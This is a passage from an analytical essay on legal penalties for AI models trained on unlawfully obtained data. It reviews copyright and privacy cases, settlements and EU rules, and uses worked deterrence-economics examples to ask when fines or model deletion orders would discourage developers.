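A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a photo agency, against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that it was not, because the weights neither store nor reproduce Getty's photos, and later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the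 German court had evidence of lyrics extracted from the model and the English court had no comparable evidence for photos. Lemley and Cooper's functional test could produce both results.

US courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper published their article. The New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft may force them to. The complaint asks for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times ...". In 2025 the judge let claims about the models' outputs proceed, but a court would normally consider destruction only after deciding liability and fair use. The models that prompted the suit are from the GPT-4 generation and are already several years old. OpenAI might therefore lose little by then, unless the order also covered later models.

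### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest copyright settlement over AI did not require the developer, Anthropic, to delete or change its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, Anthropic was at fault for how it obtained and kept the files, but its models were not the product of an unlawful use. The parties settled that August, before trial.

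A different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a fund of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. That is about $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The total would have been about $362 million at that minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Several authors objected that $3,000 was too little. The judge answered that a trial might have gone against them, and that a verdict in the billions could have run into constitutional limits on excessive awards.

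The list of works is much shorter than the list of files because the class covers only books with a standard retail identifier and a timely US copyright registration. Owners of other books keep their claims, but many cannot seek statutory damages, so suing may not be worth the cost.

According to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two collections and any copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Anthropic must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify it in writing. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* notes an exception for scanned copies, presumably because Alsup had found that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought.

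The exception for evidence could postpone the destruction for years. About a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have since filed their own suits, and Anthropic presumably has to keep relevant files until those suits end. OpenAI raised the same conflict in January 2025, when the Indian news agency ANI sought the removal of its material. OpenAI told the Delhi High Court that deleting training data would breach its duty to preserve evidence in US litigation.

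One class member, identified in the order only as Hale, asked for the deletion of Anthropic's AI models. The judge overruled the objection because the settlement could not provide that. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded Anthropic's statement that no part of either collection was in the training data of its "commercially released large language models". That wording does not cover models used only for research or internally. It also conflicts with press accounts such as Fortune (2026), which reported that the company had used the pirated books to train Claude. No trial tested the statement. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but not claims about the models' outputs or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

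AI Law Wiki lists payments into the fund of $300 million by October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million each in September 2026 and September 2027. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, a very high rate for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million, and cites a calculation that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. It also reports three notices of appeal in August, two from law firms about fees and one from a class member who objects to the terms. The class member's appeal could delay payment substantially.

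### An unlawful model with no company behind it

Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had been out of business for more than five years when it lost the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from public-domain court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the system, each containing a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". For thousands of the questions, the drafters worked from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database.

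On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the Westlaw headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, mainly because Ross used them for a very similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. It upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeal covered only originality and fair use, so the court did not decide what Ross should pay or destroy. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

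The Ross case shows that section 503(b) fits some unlawfully trained models poorly. Ross's system returned passages from public court opinions and never wrote a headnote. Unless its weights happened to retain the headnotes, the model is probably neither an infringing copy nor an article for making one. Thomson Reuters could seek the destruction of the memos, but for the model it might have to rely on an injunction against its use, which would achieve little because Ross no longer sells anything.

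### When European law can reach the model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and European regulators can order a firm to erase data it used without one. They do not have to prove that a model is a copy of anything. In 2024, during a dispute with the social network X, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on how these rules apply to AI models. X had used Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. It later gave an Irish court a permanent undertaking not to train Grok on posts from a period of about three months in 2024, but the undertaking did not require it to delete the model.

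The EDPB treats erasing the model as a fallback for when it is not possible to erase only the unlawful part of the dataset. To judge whether erasing the model is proportionate, regulators can weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and technical and financial feasibility. Considering feasibility could favour the largest developers, whose models are the most expensive to rebuild. Regulators can also order the erasure of unlawfully processed data without waiting for a complaint.

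Whether the model may still be used depends on whether it retains personal data and who is using it. If it does retain personal data and the original developer deploys it, regulators decide case by case. Firms often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interest against people's rights but not to obtain consent. When a firm relies on it, the regulator should take the unlawful training into account.

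A company that acquires a model from another developer must check for itself whether the developer trained it unlawfully. It can't claim it didn't know if a regulator or court has already found a breach, but few regulators have made findings about particular models, so most buyers will have no such warning. Regulators may expect more checking when the model poses more risk. EU law requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the European Data Protection Board does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

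If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to operating it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must examine the evidence rather than accept the developer's word, and they can still punish the original training. But a developer that meets the test may keep the skills its model learned from unlawfully used data. As in copyright, the outcome depends largely on whether an outsider can extract the data from the model.

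### Italy's orders against chatbots

Italy has some of the strictest law here, including a provision cited by the EDPB that bars anyone from using personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. The Italian regulator, the Garante, has also been the most active against chatbots, but it has mostly used temporary bans and fines.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. It did not have to retrain the model. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, in part for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI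 appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model. In January 2025 it barred DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from processing Italians' data. Neither the fine nor the ban required anyone to destroy a model. DeepSeek had already published its weights for anyone to download, so even if it had obeyed an order to erase its model, copies would have kept running elsewhere.

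### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI has received more deletion orders than almost any other company. It collected billions of face photos from the web without permission and sells police a tool that finds other pictures of the person in a photo. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in their countries. The French regulator fined it another €5.2 million the following year for not complying, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. It is not known to have paid any of these fines.

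In 2023, Clearview persuaded a British tribunal to overturn a fine of about £7.5 million. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. The European orders mainly concern the photos and the numerical face templates derived from them, so even if Clearview obeyed, it would keep its matching software and could still search for people the orders don't cover.

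Clearview is based in the US, so it could not ignore American courts as easily. People whose faces it had collected sued under several state laws, including an Illinois statute that lets individuals claim damages for unauthorised use of their biometric data. The company did not have enough cash for a conventional settlement. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved one that gives the class a claim on the value of 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. The class can collect if Clearview is sold or goes public, or it can demand a share of revenue instead. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete the database, and it gives the people in the database a financial interest in Clearview's success.

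### What Texas obtained from Meta

Texas sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2022 for using face recognition on users' photos for years. State law forbids companies from capturing biometric identifiers without consent and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sought deletion as well as money. In July 2024, Meta settled for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing.

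A deletion order could have covered DeepFace, the model behind Facebook's face recognition. Meta kept it after shutting down the feature in November 2021, though it promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The settlement let Meta keep the model. The payment was nearly as large as Anthropic's, but it equaled little more than a week of Meta's 2024 profit, which exceeded $60 billion.

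### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require changes to them. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

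These powers reach unlawful training data only indirectly. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, and must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission can fine a provider that has no such policy or publishes a misleading summary. But according to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should check whether providers meet these duties without assessing the training data work by work. Copyright owners must still go to national courts, and complaints about personal data go to the privacy regulators.

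The Commission might be able to withdraw a model from the European market if its provider persistently refused to meet these duties. The provider would still have the weights and could keep selling the model in other countries.

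## When does a penalty deter a firm from training on unlawful data?

The firms in the enforcement record mostly lost money, old data, or models they had nearly finished using. Whether such losses discourage the next developer depends on what it expects to gain by breaking the law. The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 applied the ordinary analysis of choice to crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that people offend when an offence offers them more expected benefit than other uses of their time and resources. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, the condition is

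$$g > p \times f$$

where *g* is the gain from offending, *p* the chance of incurring the penalty and *f* its size. The product of *p* and *f* is the expected sanction. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple case: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

For an AI developer, *g* is the extra profit from using unlawful data instead of the best lawful alternative. It includes the licence fees the developer saves and any profit from a better model or an earlier launch. It excludes the profit the developer could have earned lawfully.

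In this formula, a penalty that is half as likely but twice as large deters equally well. Becker pointed out that a government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily, since police and courts are expensive and fines cost society almost nothing. This works if offenders are indifferent to risk. If they like risk, raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its size by the same percentage, and Becker cited data on seven serious crimes in the US that seemed to show this. Nobody knows which description fits AI companies. A start-up whose investors already accept a high chance of total failure would probably worry less about a small risk of ruin than an established firm would.

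### A model that earns $10 million a month

Suppose a developer can train on pirated material and earn $10 million a month for 24 months, or $240 million in total, before the model is out of date. If it licenses its data instead, the model is slightly worse and earns $8 million a month, or $192 million in total. The licences cost $30 million, so the lawful route nets $162 million, which is $78 million less than the unlawful one. This example ignores the cost of training and the advantage of having money sooner. There is an even chance that an enforcer catches the developer.

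If the only penalty is a fine, it must reach $156 million to cancel the developer's $78 million gain, because the developer has a one-in-two chance of paying it.

Now suppose the enforcer deletes the model in month *t* and imposes no fine. The developer keeps the 10*t* million dollars it has already earned. Its expected earnings, in millions, are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 240 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10t = 120 + 5t$$

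This exceeds the lawful 162 when *t* is greater than 8.4, so the developer does better by breaking the law if it expects deletion after that.

Deletion costs the developer only what the model would still have earned. On launch day that is $240 million, and it falls by $10 million every month. After 8.4 months it is $156 million, so deletion at that point deters exactly as well as the fine. After 20 months it is $40 million, and once the model is obsolete, a deletion order costs the developer nothing.

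The chance of detection changes both results:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter | Latest month in which deletion deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $78 million | 16.2 |
| 75% | $104 million | 13.6 |
| 50% | $156 million | 8.4 |
| 40% | $195 million | 4.5 |
| 25% | $312 million | Never |
| 10% | $780 million | Never |

If the chance of being caught is below 32.5%, even deleting the model on the first day doesn't deter the firm, because deletion can take no more than the model's entire earnings. A fine can exceed those earnings, up to what the firm can pay.

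Enforcers have rarely acted within months. The FTC finalised its order against Everalbum 21 months after the company compiled the last of the datasets at issue, and it settled with OkCupid about 12 years after the photos were transferred. The dollar amounts in the example are invented, but the delays are real and often longer than a model's useful life.

The 8.4-month result also assumes that the developer has no replacement for the deleted model. Suppose instead that it can buy the licences and launch a lawful version immediately. Even if the enforcer deletes the unlawful model on the first day, the developer still earns the $162 million that an honest firm would have earned, and it earns $240 million if nobody catches it. Deletion alone therefore can't deter it. To restore the deterrent, the cost of retraining and of lost sales in the meantime would have to be at least $78 million, which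 is plausible for a large general-purpose model but much less so for a small, specialised one. Paravision had a replacement for its face recognition model on sale four months before the FTC proposed its order.

Disgorgement has a similar weakness. If there is only a 50% chance that a court will take exactly the $78 million attributable to the unlawful data, the developer expects to end up with $201 million, which is still $39 million more than if it had paid for licences.

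### Should the sanction follow the harm or the gain?

So far the aim has been to stop the offence whatever it costs. Economists usually ask a different question, which is how to stop it when it does more harm than good. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, the best fine for a given chance of detection is the harm divided by that chance:

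$$f = \frac{h}{p}$$

An offender who faces this fine expects to pay the harm *h*, and so goes ahead only if the gain is larger. If the developer in the example did $40 million of harm, the fine would be $80 million. The developer would expect to pay $40 million, which is less than its gain of $78 million, so it would train on the pirated material.

On this theory that is a good outcome, which most authors will find absurd. Part of the developer's gain is the $30 million in licence fees it did not pay them. More importantly, copyright gives an owner the right to refuse, and privacy law often gives the same right to the people in the data. If the aim is to protect that choice, a developer should not be able to override it by paying for the damage, so the fine has to exceed *g/p* even where the harm is small. If the aim is only to compensate owners, *h/p* is enough. Much of the disagreement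 about model deletion comes from people assuming different aims.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, found that a penalty meant to take away the offender's gain easily fails to deter when courts make mistakes. Suppose an act brings the offender $1,000 and a court underestimates the gain at $950. The offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If liability is based on the harm instead, the court can underestimate it by a lot and the offender will still expect to lose.

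They illustrated the point with a calculation for a million people, whose gains and harms each ranged evenly from $1 to $100. When courts could misjudge either figure by up to $1, basing liability on gain cut the total benefit to society by 32% from its ideal level, while basing it on harm cut the benefit by less than 1%. Even when courts could misjudge the harm by up to $25 and the gain by only $1, the loss was 4% with liability based on harm and 35% with liability based on gain.

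The result is of limited use for unlawful training. A court can be off by $25 on a harm of $80, but in privacy cases American courts often can't put any value on the loss, and if a court values the harm at zero, damages based on it don't deter. A developer's gain is also hard to measure, because a court would have to estimate how well the model would have worked without the data. Statutory damages avoid both problems by setting an amount per work. Model deletion avoids them too, but it costs the firm the model's remaining earnings, which may bear no relation to the harm or the gain.

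Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, criticizes the multiplier for imperfect detection, arguing that dividing harm by the probability of punishment often does not give the best penalty, which may be lower or higher. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, ordinarily only where the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under their approach, a developer that hid its pirated sources would need a multiplied penalty, but one that published a list of them would not.

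### Mistakes, settlements and confessions

A sanction that is too high also does damage, because firms avoid conduct that the law allows. Developers don't know exactly where the line is, since courts are still deciding when training is fair use. A developer that could lose its main product over a legally doubtful dataset may leave out material it was entitled to use, and the public gets a worse model.

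Raising the penalty doesn't necessarily make up for confused law, either. A firm compares what happens if it breaks the law with what happens if it obeys, and a court may punish it in both cases. If courts wrongly clear a share *a* of the guilty firms they examine and wrongly condemn a share *c* of the innocent ones, the offence pays when

$$g > (1 - a - c) \times p \times f$$

Deterrence weakens both when guilty firms are cleared and when innocent firms are penalized. If each error occurred 10% of the time, the fine in the worked example would have to rise from $156 million to $195 million, and an innocent firm would have a one-in-twenty chance of paying it. A clearer rule would help both honest developers and enforcers.

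Settlements also dilute deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell point out in their survey, because a defendant settles only if it expects to do worse at trial. An agency can compensate by asking for more. The FTC settled or won by default every deletion case it brought, but it was poorly placed to ask for more because it often had little to threaten a first offender with.

Their survey also describes a way to raise the chance of detection cheaply. An enforcer can offer a firm that reports itself a fine just below its expected sanction. In the worked example, a developer that confesses would pay slightly less than $78 million instead of facing a 50% chance of a $156 million fine. A firm that cares only about its average payment would prefer to confess, and deterrence would hardly change. This approach suits unlawful training because the evidence is usually on the developer's own computers. But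 it works only if the developer believes that it risks the larger fine by staying quiet.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that a party with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as it treats one of $30,000. A firm whose potential liability exceeds its assets therefore takes too many risks and too little care.

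Suppose the developer in the worked example spends its revenue as it comes in and has $60 million left when it is fined. It can pay only $60 million of a $156 million fine, so its expected sanction is $30 million, and raising the fine to $1 billion would not change that. Cambridge Analytica was in liquidation when the FTC ruled against it, Clearview could not afford a conventional settlement, and Ross Intelligence had stopped trading long before it lost its appeal.

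Deletion has an advantage over a fine when a start-up has no cash, because the start-up still has its model, which is often the only thing it owns that anyone would buy. This advantage disappears if the firm has already failed or sold itself.

Shavell also found that the type of liability affects whether poor firms take care. If a firm is liable whenever it causes harm, taking care only lowers the odds that it will have to pay. If it is liable only when it was careless, taking care removes that risk, so a firm with too little money to cover the full harm may still find care worthwhile. The FTC's deletion wording applies regardless of care, so a developer that screens its data diligently but lets in one unlawful file is as liable as one that never checked. An exemption for careful developers might give small firms a better reason to check their sources, although someone would have to define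 "careful".

Another approach is to keep out firms that could not pay a penalty. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance before they may do something risky. These requirements can shut out small firms that would have behaved well. Insurance improves a firm's incentives if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, but may weaken them otherwise. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need to inspect their training data, which few outsiders have managed to do.

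### Why worse conduct should cost more

Stigler objected to very harsh penalties because they leave an offender nothing further to lose. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he "had just as well take $5,000". The larger theft must carry a worse punishment to discourage it. Stigler called this marginal deterrence.

An order to delete every model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data imposes the same penalty for one pirated book as for a million. A developer that discovers one unlawful batch late in training might reasonably decide to use the rest, since doing so would not increase the penalty. Statutory damages work better in this respect because they increase with each additional registered book.

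Penalties for small breaches have to be low enough to leave room for higher penalties for larger breaches, but they may then be too low to deter the small ones. No formula removes this conflict. Polinsky and Shavell suggest raising both the chance of detection and the penalty for worse offences. A regulator could raise the chance of detection by using most of its inspections on developers suspected of downloading whole pirated collections.

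A harsh penalty for unlawful training may also encourage a cover-up. A developer facing deletion of its most valuable model has more reason to destroy its training records than one facing a modest fine. Unless destroying records carries a heavy penalty of its own, developers that keep accurate records will be worse off than those that destroy them.

### When a fine became a price

All this assumes that people respond to penalties roughly as the formula predicts. The best-known evidence against that comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who arrived at least ten minutes late had to pay ten shekels per child (then about $2.70),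 compared with a monthly fee of about $380.

The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. After the researchers removed the fine in week 17, the average stayed high, at about 19 over the last four weeks. At the four centres without a fine, late arrivals fell from 10 a week to about 8 over the whole period.

Gneezy and Rustichini suspect that parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The contract did not mention lateness, so before the fine parents could imagine that the centre might eventually do something serious, such as expel a child. Removing the fine did not restore that uncertainty. A second explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty when they were paying for it.

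The experiment covered only ten centres, and the researchers did not claim that fines generally backfire. They thought a very large fine would have stopped lateness. Detection was also certain, because a teacher was waiting with the child. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey and got the usual result, that fines reduced how late people expected to be. They found no sign that fines changed people's moral view of being late. But people may be less punctual in practice than their survey answers suggest.

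The information explanation fits AI developers better than the guilt explanation. For years they did not know whether unlawful training would lead to a warning, a payment of a few million dollars or the loss of the model. Each settlement narrows the range of possible outcomes. If a developer can keep its model by paying a sum it can afford, later developers may budget for that sum, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement now allows them to do. The size of a penalty and the possibility of a worse one matter more than whether a penalty exists.

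### What studies of corporate crime have found

Half a century ago Stigler complained that enforcement agencies reported their activity without showing how much enforcement was worthwhile. One of his examples was the FTC, which had inspected 12,625 plants in a year to check fur and textile labels. Researchers have since compared firms that faced different laws, inspections or penalties to see which broke the law less.

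Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of offences such as pollution, price-fixing and financial fraud. They had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19 of 40 possible combinations of intervention, type of target and study design. Most of the averages pointed towards less crime but were not statistically significant, and some interventions seemed to increase crime. Punishment also tended weakly towards less crime, with few significant results. Studies that weren't experiments, or that didn't control for other differences between firms, were more likely to find that enforcement worked, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence comes from poor research design.

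*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Among interventions used on their own, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every kind of study. Combinations of interventions consistently reduced offending by companies and by individuals within them. The researchers recommend regular inspections and some cooperation with industry, and expect a mixture of measures to have the largest effect.

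All four researchers behind the later review also worked on the earlier one, yet the two reach somewhat different conclusions. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the earlier one, by Simpson and colleagues, and low confidence in the later one, by Schell-Busey and colleagues. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a response by a leading scholar of corporate crime, praises the later review as diligent but notes the limits of most of the studies behind it. The finding about combinations is therefore promising but weak evidence by itself. The weak results for punishment are consistent with the theory, which predicts little deterrence when an agency rarely catches anyone and imposes small fines.

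The offences in these reviews are also quite unlike unlawful training. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions again next month, but a developer trains a large model once, may use the same data for years, and is often the only party that knows what the data was.

### Fines under European privacy law

European regulators have fined thousands of firms under the GDPR since 2018, so it should offer closer evidence. The ideal study would compare how firms used personal data before and after a fine, with similar unfined firms as a control group. Research has mostly measured other things, because outsiders can't see how a company uses data internally.

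Ford and colleagues (2021) studied the share prices of listed companies after GDPR fines. Prices fell by an average of about 1% within three days, and the loss in market value was usually much larger than the fine. This suggests that investors expect further costs, such as lost customers or closer supervision, so *f* may be larger than the official fine. The study doesn't show that the companies changed how they handled data.

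In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured how websites responded to the GDPR, though not to particular fines. They tracked the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, with which more than 27,000 websites shared visitors' data. A week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer of these vendors, but by the end of the year the number had returned to its earlier level. Websites may have feared very large fines at first and relaxed when none came. Advertising was also growing at the time, and some websites may have obtained consent and brought the vendors back lawfully.

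For a firm outside Europe, the chance of having to pay a fine matters as much as its size. France fined Clearview a second time for ignoring its first order, but that didn't work either. If regulators cannot collect a fine, increasing it leaves the expected penalty at zero.

### Facebook after its first order

Facebook is the clearest case of a firm that paid a penalty for breaking an FTC order about data. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly making that information public. Facebook settled without a fine. The order, final in 2012, banned further deception, required users' express consent before the company overrode their privacy settings, and called for independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook could be fined up to $16,000 for each later violation.

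In theory this was a strong deterrent. The first offence carried no penalty, but Facebook had hundreds of millions of users, so penalties for a second could in principle run into trillions. Polinsky and Shavell's survey supports raising the penalty for repeat offenders when the ordinary one is too low, as it was here. The assessments should also have raised the chance of detection.

Facebook continued to let apps collect data about users' friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica's supplier got most of its profiles. Facebook learned about the consultancy in December 2015. The accounting firm PwC nevertheless reported, in its assessment of the period from early 2015 to early 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers had published the story.

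In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, far more than any earlier privacy penalty. This was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $56 billion and less than a quarter of its profit. Its shares rose on the day in July when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the sum. Facebook had told investors in April that the case might cost $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise mostly shows relief that the penalty was no worse. Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, later wrote in an article quoted by Wilf-Townsend that corporate reoffending "has become normalized and calculated as the cost of doing business".

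The 2019 settlement created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order too, and had misled parents about who their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to ban the company, by then called Meta, from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta denied the allegations and went to court to stop the proceedings.

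Chopra's explanation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the history. Facebook might have behaved even worse without the orders. A firm under an order gets more scrutiny than its competitors, so the FTC is more likely to find its violations. And a company that keeps launching products has new chances to break a broad privacy promise, sometimes through carelessness. The case does show that a very large theoretical penalty had little effect while the company had reason to think nobody would impose it.

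Meta closed Facebook's face recognition feature in November 2021, months after a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Illinois users over the feature. The company cited public concern and uncertainty about the rules. It kept the underlying model, and the feature had never been central to its business, so Meta lost little by closing it.

### Have developers changed where they get their data?

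Anthropic changed how it obtained books before any authors sued it, though music publishers had already sued it over song lyrics in October 2023. Judge Alsup's ruling of June 2025 says the company downloaded pirated collections in 2021 and 2022, then became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired a former manager from Google's book-scanning project, and it then spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. Authors sued that August, and the case settled a year later. The risk of a penalty therefore seems to have affected the company more than the penalty did. But that risk did not lead Anthropic to delete the pirated copies, and it had to pay mainly because it kept them.

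The music generators Suno and Udio moved toward licensed training data only after the three largest record companies sued them in June 2024 for training on copyrighted recordings. In October 2025 Universal Music settled with Udio, and the two announced a new service trained on licensed music. Warner Music settled with both start-ups the following month. Suno said it would release licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing models when the new ones launched.

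These examples come closest to what a deterrence theorist would hope for, since a developer under threat agreed to replace its models and pay for its data. But the record companies made licensing part of the bargain, so the change may be weak evidence about developers that nobody has sued. The start-ups also gained permission, which scraping could not have given them, to let users work with the voices and songs of artists who agreed to take part. And they kept earning from the old models in the meantime, which is the timing problem from the worked example.

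Deals with news publishers are more numerous and harder to interpret. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press archive in July 2023 and signed with News Corp in May 2024. In May 2025, Amazon agreed to license material from The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft but not Amazon. The earliest agreements came long before any developer had paid a large sum over training data, so settlements can't have caused them, though fear of lawsuits might have.

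Developers had other reasons to sign licences. Many news sites now block AI companies' web crawlers, and a licence brings a reliable supply of new articles. It also lets a chatbot quote recent news, which is a separate use from training. Some publishers presumably signed because they needed the money, and some developers because a friendly publisher is useful in a copyright dispute. A developer can sign licences and still train on everything else it finds on the web.

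Legal pressure seems to have pushed developers towards cheaper precautions. Utsunomiya and colleagues write that developers increasingly respond to complaints with output filters, opt-outs and attempts to remove data after training, because checking everything in advance is too expensive. They offer this as background to a legal argument and did not survey developers. Still, this is what the formula would predict if developers expect courts to accept a filter, since the filter would then lower the expected sanction without any change in the data.

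To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know what developers trained on before and after each settlement, which is secret for most large models. The public summaries of training content that the EU AI Act requires may eventually help. Companies announce their licences but say little about what they copy without one, so counting licensing deals will tend to exaggerate how much training practices have changed.

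## How can a firm obey an order and keep what it gained?

The worked example so far assumes that a firm loses everything a deleted model would still have earned. In practice the firm may lose much less, because it may have moved its customers to a newer model before the order arrived, or used the deleted model to train another one that the order doesn't cover. Retained value is the share of a deleted model's remaining worth that the firm keeps after complying. A fairly small share is enough to make the offence profitable.

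In the example, a developer expects $162 million if it obeys the law. If it trains on pirated material instead, it earns $10 million a month for 24 months unless an enforcer catches it, which happens half the time. An order that deletes the model in month 3 cuts the expected return to $135 million, so the offence does not pay. But suppose the developer keeps half of the $210 million that the model would have earned after month 3. Its expected return, in millions, is then

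$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 240 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (30 + 105) = 187.5$$

which is $25.5 million more than it would make by obeying the law. It breaks even if it retains about 26%, or $54 million. More generally, if *R* is what the model would still have earned and *r* is the share the firm retains, the order deters when

$$p \times (1 - r) \times R > 78$$

because $78 million is the gain from the offence. Retaining half the value therefore weakens an order exactly as much as halving the chance of detection. The table gives the largest share the developer can retain before the offence pays.

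| Month of the order | 50% chance of detection | 75% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 3 | 26% | 50% | 63% |
| 6 | 13% | 42% | 57% |
| 12 | Pays anyway | 13% | 35% |

A firm usually has to spend something to retain value, for example on the computing power to train a successor, so *r* should be net of that cost.

### Replacing the model before the order takes effect

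A deletion order does little harm to a firm that has already stopped using the model. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, thought the Everalbum order important because a company that keeps an unlawfully trained model keeps the gains from its misconduct. But the order covered only models developed with faces from the company's photo app, so it did not cover the replacement, which the company said was developed without them. In its 2022 compliance report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world in face recognition tests. Closing the app may not have hurt the company much either, since it blamed the closure on competition from Apple and Google, according to the law firm Weil. The order also took no money, so the company kept whatever the old system had earned.

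The procedure also gives firms time to keep selling the model. The FTC proposed the Everalbum order in January 2021, finalised it in May and then allowed 90 days to destroy the models, so the company had about seven months after the terms became public. In the worked example, a developer that learned the terms in month 3 and went on selling the model for seven months would keep a third of the model's remaining value, which is above the break-even share. If it sold the model for only the 90 days, it would keep 14%.

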